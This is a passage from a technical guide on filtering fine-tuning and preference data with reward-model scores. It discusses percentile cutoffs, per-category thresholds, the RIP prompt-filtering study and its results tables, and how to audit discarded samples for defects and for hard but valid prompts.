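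A fixed score cutoff is a poor way to control how much data remains, though it may keep quality fairly steady. It is safer to set the cut as a percentile, record the corresponding score, and recalculate that score whenever the reward model or the data changes. If the old score would now remove half as much data or twice as much, it is worth reading some examples near the cut before continuing.

### How much to remove

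A stricter cutoff removes more defective pairs, but also more good pairs for each defective one. This would happen, for example, in a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of them defective, scored by a reward model that tends to rank defective pairs low but makes many mistakes.

| Cut | Defective pairs removed | Good pairs removed | Pairs left | Defective share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
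| none | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10% |
| lowest 10% | 500 | 500 | 9,000 | 5.6% |
| lowest 30% | 800 | 2,200 | 7,000 | 2.9% |

The 30% cut is less attractive than the last column makes it look, despite its clear advantage there, because 1,700 of the 2,000 extra pairs it removes are good and only 300 are defective. The 10% cut removes one good pair for every defective one, while extending it to 30% removes nearly six good pairs for each additional defective one. That is still better than deleting pairs at random, which would remove nine.

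Whether the extra cut is worthwhile depends on how much harm a defect does. Let d be the defective share of the next slice of data, and let v be the number of good pairs whose loss would hurt the trained model as much as keeping one defective pair. Removing the slice helps if

d × v > 1 − d

For the lowest 10%, d is 0.5, so the cut helps if v is above 1. For the slice between 10% and 30%, d is 0.15, so v has to be above 5.7. For the rest of the data, v would have to be above 34, and that threshold doesn't account for the fact that removing it would leave nothing to train on.

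Nobody knows v exactly, but it is probably high for confidently wrong answers and low for slightly clumsy ones. It also depends on the size of the dataset. Losing 1,700 good pairs matters more in a dataset of 9,000 than in one of 900,000, particularly if those pairs cover tasks that the rest of the data does not.

Even if the reward model ranked all 1,000 defective pairs at the bottom, a 30% cut would still discard 2,000 good ones. A developer should therefore estimate the share of defects from a random sample before choosing a percentile, and have a good reason for cutting much more than that share.

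*RM-Distiller* (2026) found that both loose and strict cuts can hurt, though in a different kind of filter. It trains a reward model on pairs of answers in which a larger model has improved the worse one, and drops pairs whose scores are too close. The reward model performed best with a minimum difference of 3. The paper suggests that a lower threshold let in rewrites that were hardly improvements, while a higher one removed the subtle comparisons from which the model learns fine distinctions. Because this threshold applies to the difference between answers to the same prompt, it can't be used to decide where to cut a pooled list. The study in the next section compares several percentile cuts on chat prompts by training on the data each one keeps.

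### Cutting within task categories

Applying one score cutoff to all tasks can remove a much larger share of the data for some tasks than for others. For example, a dataset might contain 8,000 chat pairs with a mean score of 1 and 2,000 maths pairs with a mean of −1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Removing everything below −0.5 would discard about 7% of the chat pairs and 69% of the maths pairs.

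For chat, the cut is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so it removes about 7% of the pairs, or 534. For maths, it is half a standard deviation above the mean and removes about 69%, or 1,383. The filter removes only 19% of the data altogether, but it reduces the share of maths from 20% to under 8%, which the overall retention rate does not show.

Real scores do differ between tasks in this way. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for answers about images and videos as well as text. The model's average scores differed between general questions, questions about documents and other text-heavy images, and reasoning problems. The paper notes that Hou and colleagues had found the same for ChatGLM, where rewards varied widely both within and between tasks, even though they had added a training penalty that pulled all scores towards zero.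 Hou and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the style and length of the answers and how well the reward model can tell good from bad on each task, among other things. They do not consider a high score a reliable sign of quality unless one also considers the prompt and the task.

Filtering can also reduce the share of tasks other than maths. The strict first filter that Djuhera and colleagues tried reduced the shares of advice seeking, creative writing, reasoning and requests for information. Their filter also used prompt ratings, so the rewards may not be the only cause. A developer cannot assume which tasks a filter will reduce and should count the removed pairs by category.

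The obvious remedy is to remove the same percentage of pairs from each category, starting with the lowest scores. In the invented example, removing 19% of each would take out about 1,534 chat pairs and 383 maths pairs, leaving maths at 20% of the data. The cutoff score would be about 0.13 for chat and −1.87 for maths. Using different cutoffs is fair if the two-point gap between the categories' mean scores is arbitrary.

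If the gap reflects a real difference in quality, cutting both categories at the same percentile removes too few maths pairs and too many chat pairs. Suppose 400 chat pairs (5%) and 800 maths pairs (40%) are defective. Even with a perfect ranking within each category, removing 383 maths pairs leaves 417 defective ones, about a quarter of the maths pairs that remain. Removing 1,534 chat pairs discards at least 1,134 good ones, since only 400 are defective. The pooled cut at −0.5 removes enough pairs from both categories to catch every defect, if the ranking within each is good enough.

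It is better to set a separate percentile for each category, based on how many defects people find in a random sample of about 100 pairs. If 40 of 100 maths pairs are defective, the true share is probably between 30% and 50%. If 5 of 100 chat pairs are defective, it is probably between 2% and 11%. Those ranges are wide, but they are far enough apart to show that the two categories need different cuts. The categories should be broad, because a hundred narrow ones would require people to check 10,000 pairs.

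Djuhera and colleagues used looser cutoffs to restore the categories that had shrunk. They accepted single-turn examples with top-rated prompts if the reward was above the lowest quarter, and those with merely "good" prompts if it was in the highest quarter. They also accepted multi-turn conversations with "good" prompts, but still required the highest reward. In a trial on a tenth of the data, this added about 3,000 examples to 80,000.

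The Llama model's score on a grade-school maths test rose from 66.6% to 69.5%. Its coding score rose from 48.8% to 51.2%, which is only four more of the test's 164 problems. The average over all fourteen tests rose from 48.3% to 48.6%, still slightly below that of a model trained on 100,000 unfiltered SmolTalk examples. Restoring the lost categories seems to have helped a little, but it did not make the filter clearly worthwhile at this scale.

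### Scores at the extremes

Very low scores may be more trustworthy than middling ones, which is another argument for a small cut at the bottom. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this on programming problems, where running the code shows whether an answer is correct. A model wrote ten answers to each of 164 problems, and a reward model scored them. The researchers grouped answers with similar scores, calculated the share of correct answers in each group, and repeated the process ten times. The share stayed much the same across repetitions at high and low scores but varied more in the middle. They saw the same pattern on two other sets of programming problems and two sets of maths problems.

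Zhang and colleagues used this to improve reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, the reward model ranks them, and training uses mostly the answers whose scores are likely to be reliable. One version uses only the best and worst answers. Another uses the best answer half the time and a random one of the others the rest of the time. Models trained with these versions solved 82.4% and 82.9% of the 164 problems, compared with 78.1% for ordinary training and 80.2% for training on all the answers.

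Versions that chose answers by fixed score thresholds reached 81.7% and 81.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ranks depend less than fixed thresholds do on how a particular reward model's scores are distributed. This explanation is plausible, but the results differ by only one or two problems. They also ranked answers to the same prompt against each other, so a percentile cut over a whole dataset does not have the same advantage.

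The finding suggests setting the cutoff near the bottom of the score range, for example by removing the lowest 10%, where scores are fairly stable. A cutoff at the median would separate examples with similar scores in the range where scores are least reliable.

Low-scoring groups can still contain good answers. Zhang and colleagues' finding is about the average of each group, and an average can be stable without being close to zero. If 20% of the answers in the lowest group are correct every time, the scores there are reliable in their sense, but deleting the group discards those correct answers. One of their examples is a correct program for converting fractions to decimals that got a low reward. They describe its code as harder to read because it packs several operations into one line.

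Supervised fine-tuning makes every answer in the data more likely, including the bad ones, so Zhang and colleagues' success with the worst answers is not evidence against removing such answers beforehand. Bad answers are useful in reinforcement learning because it can make them less likely. When Zhang and colleagues trained on only the best answer to each prompt, the result fell to 75.8%, below ordinary training. The reliability tests covered only code and maths, so it is also unclear how far the pattern extends. Zhang and colleagues expect it to hold for general helpfulness too, because answers that people find hard to judge should also be hard for a reward model.

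Some tools set a maximum score as well as a minimum. OpenDCAI's *RMFilter* (2025), part of a data-preparation toolkit called DataFlow, by default keeps only pairs that score between 0.2 and 0.8. The scores come from an OpenAssistant reward model and range from 0 to 1, according to OpenDCAI's *RMSampleEvaluator* (2025), the scoring tool behind the filter. With the default settings, the filter therefore deletes the highest-scoring pairs along with the lowest.

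OpenDCAI describes the purpose as removing undesirable or low-quality answers, which explains the minimum but not the maximum. A maximum might be useful because reward models sometimes overrate a feature such as length, and the pairs with the highest scores may have the most of it. Zhang and colleagues also found an incorrect program with a high reward, which mixed up two correct methods in a way that even GPT-4 could hardly detect. But on average their high scores were among the most reliable, so a maximum is likely to discard many of the best examples. A developer should set one only after reading a sample of the top-scoring pairs and finding something wrong with them.

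The example in OpenDCAI's documentation shows that defective pairs can also score well above the bottom of the range. The prompt is a question about how to calculate the greatest common divisor of five numbers in Python. The answer congratulates the user on a function they never supplied, and it contains no code. The pair scores 0.70 and passes the filter. With the default maximum of 0.80, a minimum high enough to remove it would keep only pairs that score between 0.70 and 0.80.

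## A worked example: filtering chat prompts before preference training

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested reward-score filters by training a chat model on the data each filter kept. Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), the method they developed at Meta, discarded more than three quarters of the training prompts, and the trained model did better on three chat benchmarks.

RIP filters prompts for preference training, not instruction-response pairs for supervised fine-tuning. It relies on the worst of many answers to a prompt, which an ordinary dataset doesn't contain. But Yu and colleagues also tried a filter close to the ordinary one, and it had a small effect.

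### Two hypotheses about bad prompts

Yu and colleagues started from the hypotheses that unclear or contradictory prompts tend to produce poor answers, and that these answers vary widely in quality because it isn't clear what the user wants. If a prompt contains only code, for example, one answer may rewrite the code, another may explain it and a third may continue it.

If both hypotheses hold, a developer can find bad prompts without reading them by having a model answer each prompt many times and scoring the answers. But a hard, valid prompt can produce the same pattern of scores.

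### From prompts to preference pairs

The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. Yu and colleagues removed non-English prompts and about 70,000 near-identical requests for image descriptions. This left 190,000 opening messages, of which they used 20,000 in the main experiment.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, or 1.28 million in all. ArmoRM, which made the best selection of the six reward models in the pooled test described earlier, scored them. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. The researchers then trained the same Llama model on these pairs with DPO. The loss for one pair is

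−log σ( β [ log( p(y_best | x) / p₀(y_best | x) ) − log( p(y_worst | x) / p₀(y_worst | x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave to it, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the worst answer also affects what the model learns, because the loss includes it.

### Three measures and their thresholds

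RIP keeps a prompt only if it passes three tests:

- The worst answer's score is at least 0.126.
- The worst answer's length is at least 1,878, apparently in characters.
- The gap between the best and worst scores is below 0.042.

Each threshold is roughly the median of its measure. Yu and colleagues tried cuts at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the medians worked best. The paper's table of settings reverses the gap condition. Both the text and the results support keeping prompts with small gaps.

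Suppose the answers to one prompt score between 0.140 and 0.170, and the answers to another score between 0.090 and 0.175. If the worst answers are long enough, RIP keeps the first prompt and drops the second. An ordinary filter that used only the best answers would rank the second prompt higher, because its best answer scores higher.

The prompt offset can affect the first test but cancels in the gap. The gap test can still be biased toward some prompts if the reward model's scores are more spread out on some kinds of task than on others.

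The first two tests leave 6,762 prompts, and the third reduces them to 4,538, or 23% of the original data. Three independent cuts at the median would leave an eighth of the data, or 2,500 prompts, so the tests remove some of the same prompts.

### Results on chat benchmarks

Yu and colleagues evaluated the models on three benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and measures how often the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions from users of a public chatbot comparison site. WildBench has 1,024 difficult requests and gives the judge a checklist for each. WildBench comes from the WildChat project, so its prompts resemble the training data.

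| Training data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| Unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Unfiltered, with a less extreme rejected answer | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Prompts graded 0 to 5 by an LLM judge, worst removed | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Prompts that an LLM judge called useful | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
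| Pairs whose two answers share many words | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP without the gap test | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP scored higher on every benchmark than training on all 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals were 35.9 to 40.1 for the unfiltered data and 41.6 to 44.9 for RIP, so the gain is larger than the benchmark's noise. RIP clearly beat the other filters only on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, at least one simpler method came within half a point of it. The gap test added less than one point on each benchmark.

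Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, with human ratings and with an LLM judge in place of ArmoRM.

| Experiment | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, WildChat | 40,000 → 17,725 | 54.3 → 67.7 | 70.5 → 82.9 | 55.3 → 58.8 |
| The same, filtered using the 8B model's answers | 40,000 → 18,184 | 54.3 → 64.5 | 70.5 → 76.7 | 55.3 → 58.6 |
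| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 with human ratings | 10,161 → 5,081 | 25.2 → 34.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 37.1 → 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat with an LLM judge | 16,837 → 5,999 | 40.1 → 44.3 | 41.1 → 42.5 | 42.5 → 43.9 |

The first 70B experiment is the strongest evidence for the method, because the researchers reused the thresholds they had chosen for the 8B model. Those thresholds kept 44% of the prompts this time. The larger model presumably wrote better answers, and it wrote only 32 per prompt, so its worst answer was less likely to be very bad.

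The best filter in the HelpSteer2 experiment selected prompts by answer length rather than ratings. It kept prompts whose worse answer had a length of at least 1,303, which improved the AlpacaEval 2 result by more than nine points. Human ratings still determined which answer in each pair was better.

### Cutting by one score at a time

Before combining the measures, Yu and colleagues tested each one separately. They dropped a percentage of the prompts, trained the 8B model on the rest and had ArmoRM score its answers to 470 validation prompts. Cutting prompts by their best answer's score is the closest to ordinary filtering, since it ranks them by the quality of the answer the model is meant to learn from.

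| Prompts dropped | By best answer's score | By worst answer's score | By worst answer's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.18305 | 0.18305 | 0.18305 |
| lowest 10% | 0.18325 | 0.18411 | 0.18377 |
| lowest 25% | 0.18409 | 0.18405 | 0.18340 |
| lowest 50% | 0.18393 | 0.18566 | 0.18571 |
| lowest 60% | 0.18380 | 0.18797 | 0.18593 |
| lowest 75% | 0.18333 | 0.18795 | 0.18473 |

Cutting by the best answer's score helped most at 25%, where it raised the validation score by about 0.001, and helped less at stricter cuts. Cutting by the worst answer's score at 60% gave nearly five times that gain. The two methods differed little at milder cuts. At 10%, cutting by the worst answer's score gave a gain of about 0.001, compared with 0.0002 for the best answer's score, and at 25% the gains were equal.

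It's hard to tell how much a gain of 0.001 matters. In another experiment, the researchers kept all the prompts but used the answer at the 25th percentile of each prompt's scores as the rejected one, instead of the lowest-scoring answer. This gave a validation score of 0.1842, about the same as the 25% cut. The resulting model did no better than the ordinary unfiltered one on AlpacaEval 2, but scored about three points higher on each of the other two benchmarks.

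Comparison with the full dataset also puts the filters at a slight disadvantage, because they leave less data to train on. Training on a random sample of 10,000 prompts gave a score of 0.1820. Compared with a control of the same size, dropping half of the prompts by the best answer's score raised the result by about 0.002, and dropping half by the worst answer's score raised it by nearly 0.004. Each score is a single reported value without an error range, so small differences may be noise.

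On HelpSteer2, filtering prompts by the human rating of the better answer barely changed the validation score, which was 0.1458 without filtering and 0.1461, 0.1454 and 0.1465 after dropping the lowest-rated 25%, 50% and 75%. Dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest rejected answers raised the score to 0.1513.

An ordinary filter may still work despite these results. The best of 64 answers is usually decent, so most of the answers an ordinary filter is meant to catch had already been removed before filtering. A typical instruction dataset contains some plainly wrong answers. HelpSteer2 is closer to this, but choosing the better of two answers still removes some bad ones. The results do suggest that once each prompt has a reasonable answer, the score of that answer is a poor guide to whether the prompt is worth keeping.

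### Disagreement over the gap

The gap is the most disputed of the three measures. In the WildChat tests, keeping the half of the prompts with the smallest gaps raised the validation score to 0.18542, while keeping the other half lowered it to 0.17993. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also favours small gaps, though it calculates them from the language model's own probabilities. But *Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to pairs with a small gap, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that such pairs train a model poorly. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that existing measures of the gap often contradict each other on the same data.

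Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. *Finding the Sweet Spot* chose among answers to the same prompt, and the best pairs usually had one score two standard deviations above the prompt's mean and one the same distance below. RIP compares score gaps across prompts. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 64 answers are on average about 4.7 standard deviations apart, so even a prompt with a small gap by RIP's measure has two answers that are far apart relative to the spread of its own scores.

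In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite of RIP's rule on HelpSteer3, a newer set of rated answers. They kept the pairs with the largest gaps, while RIP keeps those with the smallest. They report that this filtering, which they call "RIP-style", lowered average benchmark results by 1.1 points for a Llama model and 0.7 for a Qwen model. Because the rule was reversed, the drop agrees with the WildChat tests and does not refute RIP.

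### The prompts that RIP removed

To check whether RIP removes bad prompts, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and a large Llama model grade WildChat prompts from 1 (useful) to 5 (harmful for training), without showing them any answers. They counted a prompt as low-quality if both models graded it 4 or 5. To identify unsafe prompts, they had the same two models answer each prompt three times and counted it as unsafe if any answer was a refusal on safety grounds.

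| Filter | Low-quality prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 12.27% |
| Worst answer's score | 10.4% | 0.04% |
| Worst answer's length | 13.9% | 0.02% |
| Gap | 17.7% | 8.07% |
| All three | 8.9% | 0.00% |

The share of low-quality prompts fell by more than half, which supports the first hypothesis. But most of the prompts RIP removed were not low-quality by this definition. If the percentages hold for all 20,000 prompts, about 4,580 were low-quality before filtering and 400 afterwards, so low-quality prompts made up roughly 4,200 of the 15,500 that RIP discarded, or 27%. Even if none of the unsafe prompts were also low-quality, the two groups would make up only 43% of what it removed. The true share of bad prompts is probably somewhat higher, since the researchers noticed that the two models sometimes gave a bad prompt a 2 or 3.

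Yu and colleagues also looked at groups of similar prompts that had disappeared. They describe four groups that the tests on the worst answer had mostly removed:

- 804 fragments of film or play dialogue with no request
- 646 requests for a very short reply to a chat message
- 466 requests, mostly for comic stories about fictional characters
- 279 prompts that were mostly excerpts from stories, also with no request

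The dialogue and story fragments are the kind of prompt the filter is meant to catch. The other two groups, about half of the 2,195 prompts, are clear requests. RIP removed the requests for short replies largely because the replies were short, as the users had asked. Yu and colleagues argue that such replies are generic and teach the model little. That may be true, but a model that never trains on them sees no examples of brief replies. The comic stories did badly because the Llama model tended not to write them in detail.

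The gap test removed many technical prompts, including requests to improve code, write a program or install software. Yu and colleagues concede that prompts with a large gap are not necessarily low-quality, but suggest that vague wording combined with very different answers makes them less useful for preference training. This is a weak reason to delete them if a developer wants the model to improve at technical help.

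### Why refusals disappear

Unsafe prompts almost vanished because refusals are short and get low scores. One refusal among a prompt's 64 answers is enough for the prompt to fail both tests on the worst answer. If a model refuses a request only 2% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 answers is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. RIP can therefore remove borderline requests that the model nearly always answers.

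For preference training, removing these prompts may be better than keeping them as they are. If the worst answer to a dangerous request is a refusal and the best is a longer answer that complies, DPO teaches the model to refuse less. Removing the pair avoids this but leaves the model without any example of when to refuse. Yu and colleagues present the removal of unsafe prompts as an advantage, but they leave testing the safety of the trained models to future work.

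Low scores for refusals would do more direct harm in supervised fine-tuning. A dataset may contain refusals that its developers wrote on purpose, and a single score cutoff for the whole dataset would delete many of them if the reward model scored them as low as ArmoRM did. It is safer to identify the refusals first, exempt them from the cutoff, and check separately that they are appropriate.

### Other explanations for the gain

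Yu and colleagues used ArmoRM to choose the best and worst answers, supply the scores for filtering and grade the validation answers. They used the validation scores to decide when to stop training and to compare filtering cutoffs. A higher validation score could therefore mean only that the model had learned to produce answers that ArmoRM scores highly. The benchmarks are better evidence because they did not use ArmoRM. Longer answers don't explain the filtered model's win, since its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were slightly shorter than the unfiltered model's (2,048 characters on average, compared with 2,134).

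Yu and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered training sets at several sizes, and the filtered sets did better at every size, so the gain does not come from using less data either. With 20,000 filtered prompts, the model scored 58.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.4 for the same number of unfiltered ones. Collecting 20,000 filtered prompts would take about 88,000 prompts and 5.6 million answers at the main experiment's retention rate. Filtering with 8 answers per prompt instead of 64 still helped, but the gain in the validation score fell from 0.0067 to 0.0039.

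RIP improved the training data, but it is less clear that removing bad prompts was the reason. When a large Llama model graded the prompts directly, removing the worst fifth did not improve the AlpacaEval 2 result. Choosing a less extreme rejected answer, without removing any prompts, achieved more than half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and almost three quarters on WildBench. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding pairs in which the rejected answer is a refusal or a fragment, since the model learns little from telling these apart from a full answer. Yu and colleagues reply that the milder pairing scored well below RIP on the validation set (0.1842 against 0.1898), and so they favour bad prompts as the explanation.

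An experiment with synthetic data gives the best evidence that the prompts themselves matter. The 8B model wrote 20,000 new prompts after seeing examples from the filtered WildChat prompts, and another 20,000 after seeing examples from the unfiltered ones. Without any further filtering, training on the first set gave 53.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 43.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 49.1 and 38.5 for the second. RIP must have selected for something in the prompts that the model could imitate, which may have been clarity or a tendency to ask for long answers.

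*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by many of the same researchers, repeated the test with a different reward model. They trained the 8B model on 5,000 pairs from WildChat, with and without the filter, and used two judges.

| Judge | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.1 → 57.6 | 52.7 → 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 → 44.5 | 42.6 → 41.7 |

The gains were as large as in the first paper when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but they almost disappeared when GPT-4o was. Both judges graded the same models, so much of the improvement may be in qualities that GPT-4 Turbo rewards and GPT-4o does not.

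The *CoT-Self-Instruct* experiments on maths and science questions avoid this problem because a program can check the answers. The researchers dropped questions whose worst answer scored below the median and compared training sets of 893 questions each. Filtering raised average accuracy from 49.1% to 52.2% when a stronger model supplied the target answers, but only from 41.0% to 42.1% when a weaker one did. The experiments used reinforcement learning, so they too are indirect evidence about supervised fine-tuning.

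The researchers also noticed that a single threshold for all prompts changed the mix of topics, so they stopped using one for synthetic chat prompts. Instead, they paired example prompts from the same category, generated 32 new prompts from each pair, and kept the one whose worst answer scored highest.

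## Checking the discarded samples: defects and hard but valid prompts

RIP removed many clear requests along with the bad prompts, and an ordinary filter can do the same. People have to read some of the discarded samples to find out how often this happens.

### Which pairs to read and how to label them

A useful audit draws random samples from three places:

- the whole discarded set
- the pairs just above the cut, such as the next 5% of the dataset by score
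- everything the filter kept

The discarded sample shows how much good data the filter removes. The pairs just above the cut show whether a stricter cut would be worthwhile, because their share of defects is the d in the inequality d × v > 1 − d. The kept sample shows how many defects the filter misses.

The developer should mix the samples and hide the scores, since readers who know that a pair was discarded will look harder for a fault. Readers then give each pair one of these labels:

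- **Defective answer:** the prompt is clear, but the answer is wrong, incomplete or off the subject.
- **Defective prompt:** nobody could tell what the prompt asks for, or it lacks the text it refers to.
- **Sound:** the prompt is clear and the answer is worth learning from.

If both the prompt and the answer are bad, "defective prompt" is the better label, because a new answer would not fix the sample. Readers should also note whether the task is difficult. A sample with a hard but valid prompt is labeled "sound" if the answer is good and "defective answer" if it is not. The filter should have kept the first kind of sample. With the second, it correctly removed a bad answer but also discarded a prompt worth keeping.

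Readers must be able to do the task themselves, or at least check the response, since a wrong proof can look as convincing as a correct one. It also helps to have two people label part of the sample independently, because a reader who wrongly calls 5% of sound pairs defective would find about ten defects in a flawless set of 200.

### What 200 examples can show

Suppose the filter discarded 20,000 pairs and people read a random sample of 200. The table gives 95% intervals for the true share of defects, calculated with Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

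| Defective pairs found | Share of sample | 95% interval | Defective pairs among all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 3–9% | 500–1,800 |
| 60 | 30% | 24–37% | 4,800–7,300 |
| 100 | 50% | 43–57% | 8,600–11,400 |
| 160 | 80% | 74–85% | 14,800–17,000 |

This is precise enough to distinguish a filter that discards mostly bad pairs from one that discards mostly good ones. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many examples. If none of the 200 pairs has a particular defect, up to about 1.5% of the discarded set, or 300 pairs, may still have it.

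Comparisons between samples are less precise. If 30% of 200 discarded pairs are defective and 20% of 200 pairs just above the cut are, the difference is ten points, with an interval from about 2 to 18. Estimates for small groups are even less precise. If the 200 discarded pairs include 30 maths problems and 12 of those are defective, the interval for the defective share of maths problems runs from 25% to 58%. A developer who cares about a particular group should therefore sample that group separately.

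### Removal rates by task, length and language

A group's removal rate is the share of its pairs that the filter discarded. A developer can calculate it without reading any samples, so it is practical to do for every task and language, and for short and long prompts and answers.

A high removal rate can mean that the group contains many bad pairs or that the reward model scores its pairs too low. The labels help to show which. The next table shows an invented dataset of 100,000 pairs from which a filter removed 20%. Readers labelled 70 discarded pairs from each of the first two groups and 60 from the third.

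| Group | Pairs | Removed | Defective among those read | Sound pairs lost, as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 70,000 | 10,500 (15%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 6% |
| English maths | 20,000 | 7,000 (35%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 28% |
| Korean chat | 10,000 | 2,500 (25%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 10% |

The last column multiplies the removal rate by the share of discarded pairs that were sound. For maths, this is 35% × 80%, or 28%. Even if about 31% of the discarded maths pairs were defective, the upper end of the interval, the filter would have deleted sound pairs making up nearly a quarter of the maths data. Korean chat also has a higher removal rate than English chat, but its discarded pairs are just as often defective, so the Korean data itself may be worse.

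Each language deserves a separate check because reward models are often trained mainly on English. Zang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own model and warn that it may weaken the model in other languages. The people reading the discarded samples have to know the language. If the filter discards many sound pairs from a group, the developer can give that group its own cutoff, as described earlier for task categories.

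### Evidence that low scores find real defects

The argument that low scores indicate defects often rests on examples. Zang and colleagues used their reward model, InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, to look for bad data in existing image and video instruction sets, including ALLaVA and LLaVA-Video-178K. Their low-scoring examples include answers that describe things that are not there, empty answers, and questions and answers that do not match the image or video. Human experts wrote the explanations of what was wrong.

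These are real defects, and some would be hard to catch with simple rules. But because the researchers chose the examples, they don't show how common such defects are among the low-scoring samples. Zang and colleagues describe a strong correlation between low scores and problematic samples, and conclude that the reward model cleans training data effectively. The paper's main text gives no correlation coefficient or error rate, and does not compare models trained with and without the cleaning. It does test the reward model's other uses, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, by measuring the resulting answers.

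The model's benchmark results suggest that it detects some defects more reliably than others. On VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models on questions about images, its accuracy was 84.7% on general problems but only 62.5% on hallucination and 62.9% on reasoning. An empty answer or an unrelated picture is probably easier to detect than one invented detail in an otherwise accurate description. An audit of 200 low-scoring pairs would show how typical the published examples are.

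### How valid prompts end up below the cut

The simplest case is a hard prompt with a weak answer. Instruction data often contains model-written answers, which tend to be worst on the hardest requests, so those pairs score low even if the reward model scores every answer correctly. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) relies on this link when it uses the mean reward of ten sampled answers to measure a prompt's difficulty. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* also treats low-scoring questions as the ones a model needs more training on, whereas a filter deletes them.

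In other cases the answer is correct, but the reward model can't verify it. RM-Bench, a benchmark with right and wrong answers to the same prompts, gives an idea of how often this may happen. Zang and colleagues report results for seven models, including their own. The models scored the right answer higher in 85% to 96% of safety comparisons, but only 51% to 71% in maths and 50% to 59% in code. Guessing would give 50%. If a model can't distinguish a working program from a broken one, both will get roughly the score typical for that kind of prompt. When that score is low, a pooled cut removes both.

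RM-Bench also has "easy" and "hard" splits, but these are based on the style of the answers rather than the difficulty of the task. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a comparison is hard when the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that some reward models fall from above 90% on the easy split to below 50% on the hard one. The next section covers this serious weakness in handling style.

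Reward models are also weak on prompts with exact constraints. On *RewardBench 2*, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the pooled test, scored 96.4 for choosing relevant answers, 77.0 for maths and 50.0 for precise instruction following. Guessing among the benchmark's four answers would give 25. A filter that uses this model could easily discard an answer that meets an awkward word limit, because the model may not detect that the limit was met.

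Studies that sort problems by difficulty mostly test language models that write out a judgement, not reward models that return a number. *Variation in Verification* (2025) divided problems into four equal groups by difficulty. On harder problems, the verifiers recognised fewer of the correct answers, while their ability to spot incorrect ones did not change consistently. Part of the reason was that verifiers worked out their own answer for comparison and got it wrong, which happened in 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer to a problem in the hard set. A filter with this pattern would discard good answers to hard prompts. But a reward model writes no answer of its own, so the finding may not fully apply.

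Results for reward models themselves are more mixed. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, compared best-of-n with a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer. They sampled 32 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and graded difficulty by how often the answering model was right. Best-of-n did worse than the vote on easy problems and better on hard ones. The vote is easier to beat on hard problems because the most common answer is more often wrong, so this result doesn't mean that the reward model was more accurate on them.

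Li, Cao and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring wrong answer to each problem was usually rare, appearing fewer than five times in the sample. They suggest that reward models score such answers inaccurately because the answers differ from the pairs in the training data. Unfamiliar text can therefore score too high as well as too low, so a developer can't assume that an unusual request will always fall below the cutoff.

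### Lower scores for longer prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models give lower scores to answers to longer prompts, a pattern not supported by human ratings. They split the 356 single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set at the median length. For all 17 reward models they tested, answers to the longer prompts had a lower mean score, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely below zero for 15 of the models. Human helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.05, and the interval for that difference included zero.

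The interval for the human figure runs from −0.19 to 0.08, so people may also have found the answers to longer prompts slightly less helpful. The gap in model scores clearly exceeded the human one for only 10 of the 17 models. It grew to between 0.21 and 0.73 standard deviations when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included multi-turn conversations, which made up most of the longer half.

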